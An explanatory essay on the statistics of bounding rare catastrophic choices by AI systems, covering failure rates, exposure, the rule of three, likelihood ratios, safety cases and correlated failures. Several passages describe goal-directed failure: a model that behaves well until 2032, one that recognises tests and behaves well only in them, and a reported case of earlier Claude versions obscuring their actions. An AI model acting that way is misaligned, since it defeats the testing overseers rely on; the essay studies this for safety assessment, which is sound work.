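# Statistical limits on ruling out rare catastrophic choices by AI systems

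## What tests can show about rare catastrophic choices

Before releasing an AI system, developers run it on sample tasks and record what it does. The rarer a behaviour is, the more tests it usually takes to observe it. Even very rare behaviour matters if it is a *catastrophic choice*, an action that an AI system selects and whose harm is so large or irreversible that one occurrence is unacceptable. The statistical problem is to determine how improbable such an action must be, and how much evidence of that improbability tests can provide when the action never occurs in them.

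*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the problem with an imaginary engineering assistant that reads a project description and suggests an action. It must never suggest an action that causes large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. The scenario assumes the developers have a detector with a reasonable chance of catching any catastrophic suggestion. But running the detector on every output after release would cost too much, so they have to work out beforehand how likely such a suggestion is.

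Suppose the assistant's true rate is one harmful suggestion in ten million projects. A million tests would produce 0.1 harmful suggestions on average, so the assistant would have about a 90% chance of passing them all. If customers then used it on a billion projects, it would make about a hundred harmful suggestions.

The *failure rate* p is the probability of the harmful action per unit of exposure, which here is one project. The *exposure* N is the number of projects the system will handle over the period a claim covers, here a billion. The *test budget* m is the number of approximately independent tests the developer can run, here a million. A rate must be stated with its unit because its value depends on that unit. If the assistant takes 200 separate actions per project and each has a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of disaster, the rate per project is one in 500,000.

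### Three claims that a clean record might support

People who see a failure-free record tend to confuse three claims: that the model usually behaves well, that its failure rate is below some stated number, and that it will not fail during a given deployment.

A million clean tests are ample evidence that the assistant usually behaves well, provided the test projects resemble the real ones. For many AI systems, that is enough. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, notes that one misclassification in 10,000 may well be satisfactory for an image classifier that mistakes a panda for a gibbon. The same rate would be unacceptable for a doomsday device. The Alignment Research Center reserves the word "catastrophic" for behaviour that must never occur in the real world, a definition that excludes a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian.

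A claim that the failure rate p is below a stated number is more precise, and it needs a confidence level. If the million tests were independent, they support the claim, at 95 percent confidence, that p is below about three in a million. This bound does not depend on the size of the deployment.

The probability that the assistant will not fail during the deployment depends on the number of uses. If each use fails independently with probability p, the probability of at least one failure in N uses is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is close to N times p when that product is small. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give the example of a model that receives a million queries a day and answers one in a million harmfully, which produces one harmful answer a day on average. Their footnote rounds the probability of at least one such answer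 in a day to 1. The formula gives 63 percent, because some days have several harmful answers and others have none.

To have a 99 percent chance of getting through a billion projects without a catastrophe, the engineering assistant needs a failure rate no higher than about one in a hundred billion. The tests support an upper bound of three in a million, which is 300,000 times too high. The assistant's true rate could still be zero, since the test results would then look the same, so this gap does not mean that the assistant is dangerous.

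An assistant with a failure rate of one in a billion projects has a 37 percent chance of completing a billion projects without a failure, so even a successful deployment would be only modest evidence that the rate was acceptable.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define the aim of testing before release as estimating the probability that at least one query in deployment will produce the behaviour being tested for. They point out that tests can miss a failure even when the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones, because a deployed model receives far more queries than testers can try.

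### Rare situations and rare samples

A language model usually picks its output partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers on different tries. A harmful act can therefore be rare because few inputs trigger it, or because a given input triggers it on only a few samples. Angell and colleagues call these two axes of evaluation the distribution of inputs and the distribution of outputs. Jones and colleagues define a term that helps separate them, the *elicitation probability*, which is the probability that one fixed query, sampled once, produces the behaviour in question.

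Two versions of the engineering assistant could have the same failure rate of one in a million for different reasons. The trigger version makes a harmful suggestion every time it reads one particular kind of project description, and one description in a million is of that kind. The dice version makes a harmful suggestion with probability one in a million whatever it reads.

A tester who can run a million samples could write 1,000 project descriptions and run each one 1,000 times. This would have a 63 percent chance of turning up at least one harmful suggestion from the dice version, but only about a one in a thousand chance with the trigger version, because repeating a description doesn't make finding a trigger more likely. Running a million different descriptions once each would give a 63 percent chance for both versions.

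The two versions also look different after a failure appears. A tester who finds the trigger by chance can reproduce the failure at will and start looking for its cause. The dice version may fail once and then not again in another thousand runs of the same description, so the tester may well dismiss the first failure as a glitch.

Real models can mix the two patterns, and Jones and colleagues use separate measures for them. *Behaviour frequency* is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, so it captures risk concentrated in a few bad queries. *Aggregate risk* is the probability that the behaviour occurs at least once when the model is sampled once on each of n queries, so it also captures small chances that accumulate. With a threshold of one percent, the dice version has a behaviour frequency of zero, but its aggregate risk over a billion projects is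 practically 1.

Mathematically, there is little difference between randomness in a model and variation in the situations it faces. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, noted in a talk, *Low probability estimation* (2025), that one can treat a model's randomness as extra random bits in its input. The difference is large in practice, because testers can easily draw new random bits but have to think of new situations or find a source that supplies them.

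### Random error and goal-directed failure

The harmful suggestion discussed so far is a *random error*, one that simply happens at some rate, like a defect in a manufactured part. A *goal-directed failure* is a harmful action that the model takes because it serves one of the model's goals.

Hilton gives the example of a model that works out what year it is each time it receives an input. Before 2032 it behaves exactly as its developers want, and from 2032 on it does something completely different. Testers could feed it newspaper articles with altered dates, but a capable model may detect that the details are inconsistent and infer that it is being tested. This model's failure rate is zero for years and then close to one, for every copy at once. An average over the whole period would be accurate but useless, and the formula for N independent uses would not apply.

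Goal-directed failures can also occur without a rare situation. The Alignment Research Center also considers a model that cannot tell training from real use and so acts on its aim with some small constant probability. If that probability is one in a hundred million per project, a million tests have a one percent chance of revealing the act, and a billion projects would contain about ten instances. This model produces the same statistics as the dice version of the assistant.

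The Alignment Research Center argues that the difference between a benign model and one that is only pretending to be benign matters even if their statistics can look alike, because catastrophic actions are too complex for a model to hit on by accident. The pretending model would therefore act catastrophically far more often than the benign one, even if both rates were tiny. Someone who could estimate these rates, which the Center hopes to do from the model's internals, would not need much accuracy to tell the two models apart.

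This argument is persuasive for doomsday devices but weaker for agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step work with software tools, because a single command from an agent can cause a disaster. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) lists the deletion of important databases among the failures that developers already know about. An agent can delete such a database through carelessness.

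The line between accidental and intended harm is also less clear than the definitions suggest. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviews the AI company Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. By his account, Anthropic's definition of misalignment excludes honest mistakes, and the company calls misalignment "context-dependent" when it occurs only under conditions narrow enough that training and evaluation could plausibly miss them. Mowshowitz objects that the condition could simply be the model's confidence that nobody is evaluating it. This is a good objection, because such a condition would be rare in testing but hold nearly all the time in use. Mowshowitz also relays the researcher Nate Soares's point that an AI could be careless about launching other AI agents and so cause harm through them without having been misaligned itself.

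Developers often argue that a model is safe because of what it is disposed to do. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe its model Claude Mythos Preview had "dangerous coherent goals" of the kind that would raise the main risks it was considering. It also reported that earlier versions had, in rare cases, actively obscured what they were doing, but judged that this did not imply a significantly elevated risk of significantly harmful actions.

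A claim that a model is not disposed to do something covers every situation the model will meet, including those nobody tested. If the model will meet a billion situations and does it once in every hundred million, then for practical purposes it has the disposition. Ordinary tests show what the model typically does. To conclude that it will not do something, the developer needs either a bound on the rate of exceptions or some other reason to think there are none, such as an understanding of the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

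### Independence, bounds, likelihood ratios and safety cases

Two trials are *independent* if learning the result of one does not change the probability of the other. Li and colleagues assume independence in their formal model of testing, where the tester draws each input independently from a fixed distribution of the tasks that the system will meet in deployment. Real test sets often break this assumption because their writers produce many variations on a few templates. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. A thousand prompts in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1, count as about 526 independent prompts. If all the prompts in each family always give the same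 result, they count as 100. Kaur acknowledges that the correction is approximate. Adaptive attacks need a different count, because an expert who sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the reply to the last, has run one trial.

An upper *confidence bound* is the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with the results. Zero harmful outputs in 520 independent prompts give a 95 percent upper bound of 0.57 percent, or about one in 174. If the true rate were that high, a clean run of 520 would happen only one time in twenty, and less often at any higher rate. The method errs at most five percent of the time, but this does not mean there is a 95 percent probability that this particular model's rate is below 0.57 percent. The ordinary guarantee also assumes that the tester fixed the number of tests in advance. A tester who keeps checking the bound and stops as soon as it looks low enough needs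 a stricter bound, such as the one Li and colleagues construct, which stays valid whenever the tester stops.

A *likelihood ratio* is the probability of a result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. It is the factor by which the result should change the odds between them. Kaur compares a harm rate of one in 1,000 with a rate of one in 2,000. A clean run of 520 prompts has a probability of 59 percent at the higher rate and 77 percent at the lower, so the ratio is 0.77. Someone who began with even odds would lower their probability that the higher rate is correct only from 50 percent to 44 percent.

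The engineering assistant's million clean tests are much stronger evidence against some hypotheses than others. They cut the odds of a failure rate of one in 100,000, relative to one in a hundred billion, by a factor of about 22,000. For a rate of one in a hundred million, they multiply the odds by 0.99, which is almost no evidence against a rate that would still mean ten catastrophes. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in all of them would also be certain to produce a clean record, so no number of clean tests is evidence against that hypothesis.

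A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. AI researchers have since adopted them. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) deals with models that covertly pursue their own aims, and treats a safety case as a probability of unacceptable outcomes. It considers arguments that the model is unable to scheme or do harm, that outside controls would prevent the harm, and that the model is aligned, meaning that its aims are acceptable.

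A toy safety case for the engineering assistant might claim that the probability of any catastrophe over a billion projects is below one percent. That requires a failure rate of about one in a hundred billion, but the tests bound the rate at three in a million. Suppose the developer adds a monitor that misses one harmful suggestion in a thousand. This lowers the bound to three in a billion, which is still 300 times too high. The gap is larger if the harmful suggestions are goal-directed, because the model would then favour the kind that the monitor misses.

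More testing could in principle make up the difference, but it would take 300 million clean tests instead of one million. Feakins and colleagues think it is a mistake to rely on tests this way to begin with. They complain that safety cases for advanced AI tend to present a system as safe because its developer found nothing wrong with it, which they say no other safety-critical industry would accept. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout development that reduced the chance of harm, and that testing is one step among many.

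## Turning a tolerable risk into a failure rate

A target failure rate has to start from the chance of catastrophe that people would accept over a whole deployment. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) calls this a *risk tolerance*. Its example is a limit of 10 percent a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. At the time, no AI developer had explicitly set such a tolerance.

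Nuclear regulators set numerical limits on risk. In Britain, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. These serve as proxies for risk but don't specify its likelihood or severity. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 4 percent for setting a risk tolerance, partly because the company promised to bring risk to an "acceptable" level without defining what was acceptable. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that acceptable failure rates need a public decision, which no major jurisdiction had yet made.

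An assessor usually has to choose a tolerable risk and justify it. The examples below use 1 percent, which is high for a catastrophe. If ten developers each took a 1 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 9.6 percent.

### From the tolerance to the rate

The chance of at least one failure, 1 − (1 − p)^N, is one minus the chance of getting through all N decisions safely. For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p. This makes (1 − p)^N close to e^(−pN), and the chance of at least one failure close to

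1 − e^(−pN).

The chance of at least one failure depends only on the product pN. It is 1 percent when pN is 0.01, 9.5 percent when pN is 0.1, and 63 percent when pN is 1. To keep that chance within a tolerance r, the failure rate p must be no higher than −ln(1 − r)/N. For small tolerances this is almost exactly r/N, so the assessor can divide the tolerance by the number of decisions.

The product pN is also the expected number of failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses it to turn a measured failure rate into expected incidents at a given query volume. The paper repeats the calculation under several definitions of "failure" because each gives a different p, so an assessor has to choose a definition before computing a target failure rate.

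Forgetting the exposure can lead to large mistakes. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) reviewed the safety arguments for a particle collider that some people feared could destroy the Earth. One group of physicists had put the probability below two in 100 million for the planned ten-year run, and concluded that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years. But 500 million years is 50 million such runs, which makes pN equal to 1 at the physicists' own bound, and the chance of destroying the Earth during that time would be 63 percent.

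### Decisions or opportunities

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) is a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system. It requires the assessor to choose one unit of exposure, such as a request, session or transaction, before calculating anything. This choice can greatly change the target failure rate.

For a system that will make a billion decisions, like the engineering assistant with its billion projects, a 1 percent tolerance requires a failure rate of about 10^-11 per decision, or one in a hundred billion. If only 1,000 of those decisions give the system a chance to do great harm, the same tolerance requires a rate of about 10^-5 per opportunity, or one in 100,000. The number of tests needed then falls from hundreds of billions to hundreds of thousands.

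The two targets describe the same risk but rest on different assumptions. One decision in a million is an opportunity, and the system may fail on one opportunity in 100,000, or one decision in a hundred billion.

The target per decision doesn't require knowing which decisions are dangerous, but the tests must contain dangerous decisions in the same proportion as real use. A million randomly chosen tests would contain about one opportunity for great harm, so a clean result would mostly show how the system behaves when it can't do great harm.

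The target per opportunity assumes that the assessor can recognise opportunities in advance and that the other 999,999,000 decisions carry no catastrophic risk. If there are really 10,000 opportunities, a system that exactly meets the target has a 9.5 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 1 percent. The assessor might also miss opportunities that the system creates through several harmless-looking steps, for example by obtaining a password and later using it.

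One way to count opportunities is to classify a sample of real activity. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to classify 998,481 randomly sampled tool calls, the individual actions that AI agents take through software. About 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. At that rate, a billion tool calls would include eight million irreversible ones, and a 1 percent tolerance would allow about one catastrophe per 800 million irreversible calls. The count is cautious in one respect, since Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer.

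The count could also be too low, because Anthropic could only look at each call in isolation and its analysis left out tasks that only a few customers perform, where unusual dangers might well be. A random sample of a million calls would be too small to confirm that there were only 1,000 catastrophic opportunities per billion calls. Even if a perfect classifier found none in the sample, the 95 percent upper bound would be three per million, or 3,000 per billion.

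A second way is to count by permission. Srivastava's method includes an inventory of every action a system can cause, with limits that software enforces whatever the model outputs. An assessor could mark the listed actions that could do great harm, such as deleting a company's main database, and use logs to count how often the system could have taken one. This seems the better starting point for catastrophic harm because it doesn't depend on the model having tried anything. However, it depends on the limits working, and Srivastava has not yet tested the method on real deployments.

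Counting opportunities matters for ordinary harms as well. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, multiplied the rate at which models fail to refuse harmful requests by how often users make such requests. Claude 3 Haiku refused 81 percent of test requests for sexual content and 85 percent of those involving violence or extremism, which looks like much the same performance. But users ask for sexual content far more often, so the estimated exposure was 1.15 percent of all queries for sexual content and 0.12 percent for violence. (The paper's main text attaches these results to the wrong categories, but its appendix has them right.)

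### One failure can outweigh all the others

A failure rate leaves out how bad a failure is. Srivastava writes expected loss as the product of the probability of a failure, the probability that the failure leads to harm despite any safeguards, and the average severity of that harm. Two imaginary systems, each making a billion decisions with no safeguards, show how much severity can matter.

| | System A | System B |
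|---|---|---|
| Failure rate per decision | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion |
| Expected number of failures | 100,000 | 1 |
| Cost of each failure | 1 unit | 100 million units |
| Expected loss | 100,000 units | 100 million units |
| Chance of no failures | practically zero | 37% |
| Chance that a million tests find nothing | practically zero | 99.9% |

System B has a failure rate 100,000 times lower than system A's but an expected loss 1,000 times higher. To match system A's expected loss, it would need a failure rate of one in a trillion. A safeguard that stopped 99 percent of its failures would still leave it with ten times system A's expected loss.

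System B would score better on most existing tests. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that 79 percent relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity.

Real systems can have both kinds of failure. If one system had both A's small errors and B's rare disaster, the disaster would account for 99.9 percent of the expected loss. Eliminating every small error would make the system much more pleasant to use but would reduce the expected loss by only 0.1 percent.

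### When nobody can learn from the first failure

The comparison still understates how much worse system B is, because it assumes that the developers never fix anything. Suppose they could repair each system perfectly after its first failure. System A's total loss would fall from 100,000 units to one. System B's expected loss would fall only from 100 million to 63 million, because there is a 63 percent chance that it fails at least once, and the repair would come too late to prevent the loss from that first failure. The ratio of system B's expected loss to system A's would grow from 1,000 to 63 million.

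In *Low-stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano draws a distinction based on this difference. He calls a situation *low-stakes* if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain the system. This requires, among other things, that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize control of resources. If they try, retraining changes their behaviour before anything irreversible happens.

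In Christiano's formal version, ρ is the most that any single decision can matter, assuming good decisions afterwards, and k is the number of decisions the system makes before retraining takes effect. Their product ρk is the total damage the system can do before anyone can correct it. The goal is for total performance over T decisions to fall short of an ideal system's by at most a constant multiple of ρk√T. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per decision shrinks towards zero as the system keeps running and learning. Christiano acknowledges that such a bound is unproven for neural networks, but expects something similar to hold.

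The bound is meaningful only if ρk is small compared with everything at stake. If system A is retrained every million decisions, it could do at most a million units of damage between retrainings, even if every decision failed. System B could do a hundred times as much damage with one decision, and retraining it more often wouldn't reduce that amount.

Christiano calls the other part of the alignment problem "handling catastrophes" and says that it is harder to formulate. His earlier essay *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) offers a model in which a single catastrophe counts as immediate failure. Christiano therefore judges a system by two separate numbers, its probability of catastrophe and its reward if no catastrophe occurs, so good average performance can't make up for a disaster. His example is a self-driving car that speeds up in a residential area and hits a pedestrian, an accident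 that the Alignment Research Center deliberately excludes from its definition of catastrophe. A broader definition means more opportunities for a catastrophe and a stricter target for each opportunity.

Whether a decision is high-stakes depends on the setting as well as the model. If an agent deletes a database, the mistake is low-stakes when there is a good backup and may be catastrophic when there isn't. Developers can therefore give a model fewer opportunities to cause a catastrophe without changing the model. But low stakes don't guarantee safety. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps, and things could still go badly wrong there if people didn't understand the steps.

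### Copies that fail together

The exposure formula treats decisions as independent. But a deployed model usually runs as many copies with the same weaknesses, and one unusual event, such as a faulty software update, can reach all of them on the same day.

If 1,000 copies of an AI system each run a power station, and each copy has a one in 100,000 chance of a disastrous failure in a given year, the expected number of failures that year is 0.01, whether or not the copies fail independently. If they fail independently, the chance of at least one failure is about 1 percent. If they always fail together, the chance of any failure falls to one in 100,000, but a failure would hit all 1,000 stations at once.

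Correlation therefore can't push the chance of a first failure above pN. A target of r/N is still strict enough, as long as p includes the probability of whatever could make the copies fail together. If the tests never include that shared cause, the estimate of p will be too low for every copy. The model that changes its behaviour in 2032 is an extreme case of this.

How correlation affects expected loss depends on how harm adds up. If 1,000 failures do exactly 1,000 times as much harm as one, expected loss stays the same. But a country can cope with losing one power station far more easily than with losing all of them. If one failure does one unit of harm and 1,000 simultaneous failures do a million, correlation raises expected loss from 0.01 units to 10, even though it cuts the chance of any loss to about a thousandth of what it was. If one failure would already destroy everything, further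 failures add no harm, and correlation makes the system safer.

Correlation most weakens safety arguments that rely on backups. If two systems each miss a danger one time in 100,000, both miss it one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one time in 100,000 if they always miss the same dangers. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on the same base model can fail together on the same inputs.

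Using models from different companies helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models make correlated errors, and that the correlations are stronger among larger models and among those from the same company. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind answered 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. These figures probably overstate the problem, since any two forecasters who are surprised by the same event will err in the same direction. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that, in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. None of these experiments measured catastrophic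 failures, but they are reason enough not to multiply two models' small failure probabilities together without evidence that the failures are independent.

### Do tiny probabilities decide everything?

If expected loss is probability times severity, any harm, however improbable, can outweigh anything else if it is large enough. Kent first multiplies the physicists' bound of two in 100 million by a world population of six billion, which gives 120 expected deaths. No government would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people, so Kent concludes that a risk as high as the bound would be unacceptable too. Matching British policy on radiation hazards would then require a risk far below 10^-15 per year. Counting the future people who would never live, which is a contestable moral assumption, lowers the limit by a factor of ten million, to 10^-22.

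*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) shows that every way of avoiding the problem, including ignoring very small probabilities, has drawbacks. The paper's main example concerns gains, but the same argument works for harms. Almost everyone would prefer a certain harm to one that is ten times as large and 0.1 percent less likely. If the comparison is repeated 50,000 times, each time making the harm ten times larger and 0.1 percent less likely, the smaller harm seems better at every step. Together, these preferences imply accepting the original harm for certain to avoid a chance of less than one in 10^21 of an unimaginably large one. Someone who rejects that conclusion must either prefer the much larger harm at some step, for a trivial reduction in its probability, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than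 C.

Capping how bad an outcome can be would also block the argument. But Kosonen (2022) shows in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that theories with such a cap, combined with the view that the value of an outcome is a sum, can recommend options that are better for nobody and worse for some people.

Setting a failure-rate target for an AI system doesn't usually require solving this paradox. A rate of 10^-11 per decision adds up to a 1 percent chance of catastrophe over a billion decisions, and few people would consider a 1 percent chance too small to matter. Someone who ignored every chance below one in a million per decision would ignore a rate of one in ten million, which would cause about a hundred catastrophes over the same billion decisions. In *Correspondence* (1981), the philosopher Derek Parfit made a related point about the number of people at risk. He wrote that it may be irrational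 to worry about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but that most people would not say this of a nuclear engineer with the same chance of killing a million.

The objection is stronger against the severity figure. Nobody can measure whether system B's failure would cause a loss of 100 million units or 100 billion, and under an expected-loss rule, an estimate 1,000 times higher makes the target 1,000 times stricter. It is therefore better to set the target as a maximum probability for each broad level of harm, and to use expected loss mainly for comparing systems. The assessor still has to decide where each level begins, but a speculative estimate at the top of the scale can no longer push the target towards zero.

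Kent recommends agreeing on acceptable bounds well before anyone proposes a risky project, and involving experts who have no stake in it. Kent also suggests testing any upper bound on risk by asking whether one would go ahead if the true risk equaled the bound. The engineering assistant's million clean tests gave an upper bound of about three harmful suggestions per million projects. At that rate, a billion projects would produce about 3,000 harmful suggestions.

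## Working out how many failure-free tests are needed

A developer needs enough tests that an unacceptably risky system would be unlikely to pass them all by luck. If a system fails each independent test with probability p, it passes one test with probability 1 − p, and m tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^m. Let α be the largest chance of a lucky pass that the developer will accept, usually 5 percent. Then m has to satisfy

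(1 − p)^m ≤ α.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives m ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(α). Because ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

m ≥ ln(α)/ln(1 − p).

The developer needs 299 failure-free tests to rule out a failure rate of one in 100 at 95 percent confidence (α = 5 percent).

### The rule of three

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so about 3/p tests are needed, and m tests without a failure give a 95 percent upper bound of about 3/m on p. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand presented this *rule of three* to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). In one of their examples, which *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) revisits, none of 167 patients has a reaction, but the true rate could still be as high as 1.8 percent. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch,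 Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended that surgeons claiming zero deaths or complications apply the rule to any series of more than 30 patients.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence | Time for 95% at one test per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-2 | 299 | 459 | 5 minutes |
| 10^-3 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 50 minutes |
| 10^-4 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 8 hours |
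| 10^-5 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 3.5 days |
| 10^-6 | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 35 days |
| 10^-7 | 30 million | 46 million | 11 months |
| 10^-8 | 300 million | 460 million | 9.5 years |
| 10^-9 | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion | 95 years |

Raising confidence from 95 to 99 percent takes only about 50 percent more tests, but ruling out a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many. Running tests in parallel saves time but not money. At one cent per test, the 95 percent figure in the last row would cost $30 million. The engineering assistant, with its target of one in a hundred billion, would need 300 billion failure-free tests.

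These are the smallest test runs that could support each claim, and a good system may still fail them. Suppose the limit is one failure in 1,000 and the developer runs 2,995 tests. A system with half that failure rate has only a 22 percent chance of finishing without a failure, and one with a tenth of it has a 74 percent chance. If the developer allows one failure, the required number of tests rises to about 4,740, and the system with a tenth of the limit then passes 92 percent of the time. That trade is sensible for ordinary errors, but few developers would want to defend releasing a system that had made a catastrophic choice in testing.

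### How far a clean result should shift the odds

An upper bound doesn't tell anyone how much to change their mind. Kaur addresses this with the likelihood ratio of a clean result, comparing a higher failure rate p with a lower rate cp, where c is a number between 0 and 1. After m clean tests, the ratio is

[(1 − p)/(1 − cp)]^m,

which is close to e^(−mp(1 − c)) when p is small. If the developer wants a clean result to cut the odds of the higher rate to a fraction τ of what they were, the number of tests has to be at least about −ln(τ)/[p(1 − c)].

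Kaur then turns the formula round. If a developer can afford at most M tests, a clean result can reach the standard only for failure rates above about

−ln(τ)/[M(1 − c)].

If we can run 100,000 tests, a clean result will at least halve the odds of a higher failure rate against one half as high only when the higher rate is at least about 1.4 × 10^-5, or one in 72,000. Writing more varied prompts doesn't lower this boundary, because the proof already assumes that the trials are independent.

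Halving the odds that a model is unsafe is a weak standard when a failure would be catastrophic, and Kaur derives a stricter one from the harm each kind of error would do. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, a failure-free result should cut the odds by a factor of 100. The boundary then rises to about one in 11,000.

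The boundary also depends on which rates are compared. It takes many tests to distinguish a rate of p from a rate of p/2. Comparing p with zero instead halves the number of tests, and with τ = 0.05 Kaur's formula then becomes the rule of three. But a factor of two matters little when the boundary is about a million times higher than the engineering assistant's target.

Kaur points out that a stricter scoring rule, which also counts borderline outputs, can move a harm across the boundary. This raises the rate being measured, so fewer tests are needed. But the resulting claim is about borderline outputs, so someone still has to show how often they turn into catastrophes.

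### When one failure outweighs a clean record

The same comparison shows how much evidence a single failure provides. When c is one half, one failure in m tests has a likelihood ratio of 2 × [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^(m − 1). The 2 appears because the failure is twice as probable at the higher rate, and the remaining factor accounts for the other m − 1 tests, which had no failures. These are Kaur's results for 520 tests, converted from bits into changes in the odds of the higher rate.

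| Higher failure rate | Effect of a clean result on its odds | Effect of one failure on its odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | divides by 13.7 | divides by 6.8 |
| 1 in 200 | divides by 3.7 | divides by 1.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | divides by 1.30 | multiplies by 1.54 |
| 1 in 10,000 | divides by 1.03 | multiplies by 1.95 |
| 1 in 100,000 | divides by 1.003 | multiplies by 1.99 |

The first row looks odd because a failure makes the system seem safer. A system with a failure rate of one in 100 would fail about five times in 520 tests, so a single failure is better than expected. At such rates, a clean record is stronger evidence than a failure. The two are equally strong at a failure rate of about one in 750 for 520 tests, and about one in 144,000 for 100,000 tests. Below those rates, a failure is stronger evidence than a clean record, and increasingly so as the rate falls.

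A reproducible failure is also evidence that the model can produce the harmful output at all. If the testing procedure has a 1 percent chance of falsely reporting such a failure, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model is capable of it by 100. A failure-free run would barely change those odds, because a capable model that rarely produces the output would probably have passed too.

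### Tests that can tell safe models from unsafe ones

Kaur's formula also applies to *red-teaming*, in which people or programs try to provoke harmful behaviour instead of waiting for it to occur. Let q₁ be the probability that one attack campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against a safe one. If n independent campaigns all fail, the likelihood ratio is [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]^n.

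If a campaign succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones, a single failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. Getting the same reduction from ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 of them, all failure-free, when the rates under comparison are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000. If the campaign also succeeds against 85 percent of safe models, five failed campaigns together divide the odds by only 7.6. If it succeeds equally often against both kinds, its failure is no evidence. A test's value therefore depends on the gap between the two success rates, and a high attack success rate alone doesn't make it good.

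Measuring q₁ requires a *positive control*, a model that the testers already know to be unsafe in the relevant way. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed against them. The figure for safe models is harder to get, because someone has to establish that the comparison model is safe. If the target recognises the testing campaign and behaves well, q₁ will also be too optimistic, because the control model presumably didn't do that.

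Kaur's campaign figures are invented for illustration, and they don't reduce the number of tests required by the sample-size table. Failed campaigns make it less likely that the model belongs to the unsafe group, but converting that probability into a failure rate per project would require knowing how often models in each group cause harm in ordinary use.

### The worst case when the failure rate is unknown

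An assessor who has no idea what p is can still ask which value would be most dangerous. The answer is an intermediate value, because a system with a high failure rate will probably fail a test, so the developer won't release it, and a system with a very low rate will pass but will probably never fail in use.

The probability that a system passes m tests and then fails at least once in N uses is

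(1 − p)^m × [1 − (1 − p)^N].

Let r now stand for N/m, the number of uses per test, and write x for (1 − p)^m. The expression becomes x(1 − x^r). Its slope with respect to x is 1 − (1 + r)x^r, which is zero when x^r = 1/(1 + r). Putting this value back in gives the largest possible probability:

[r/(1 + r)] × (1 + r)^(−1/r).

The first factor is the probability that the worst system fails in use, and the second is the probability that it passes the tests. *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) derived the same expression for a program with one fault that runs for a period of testing and then a period of use.

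The next table applies the formula to a system that has to pass a million tests.

| Uses after release | Uses per test (r) | Worst failure rate | Worst-case chance of passing, then failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 in 1.0 million | 0.037% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 1.0 million | 0.37% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 1.0 million | 3.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 1 in 1.4 million | 25% |
| 10 million | 10 | 1 in 4.2 million | 72% |
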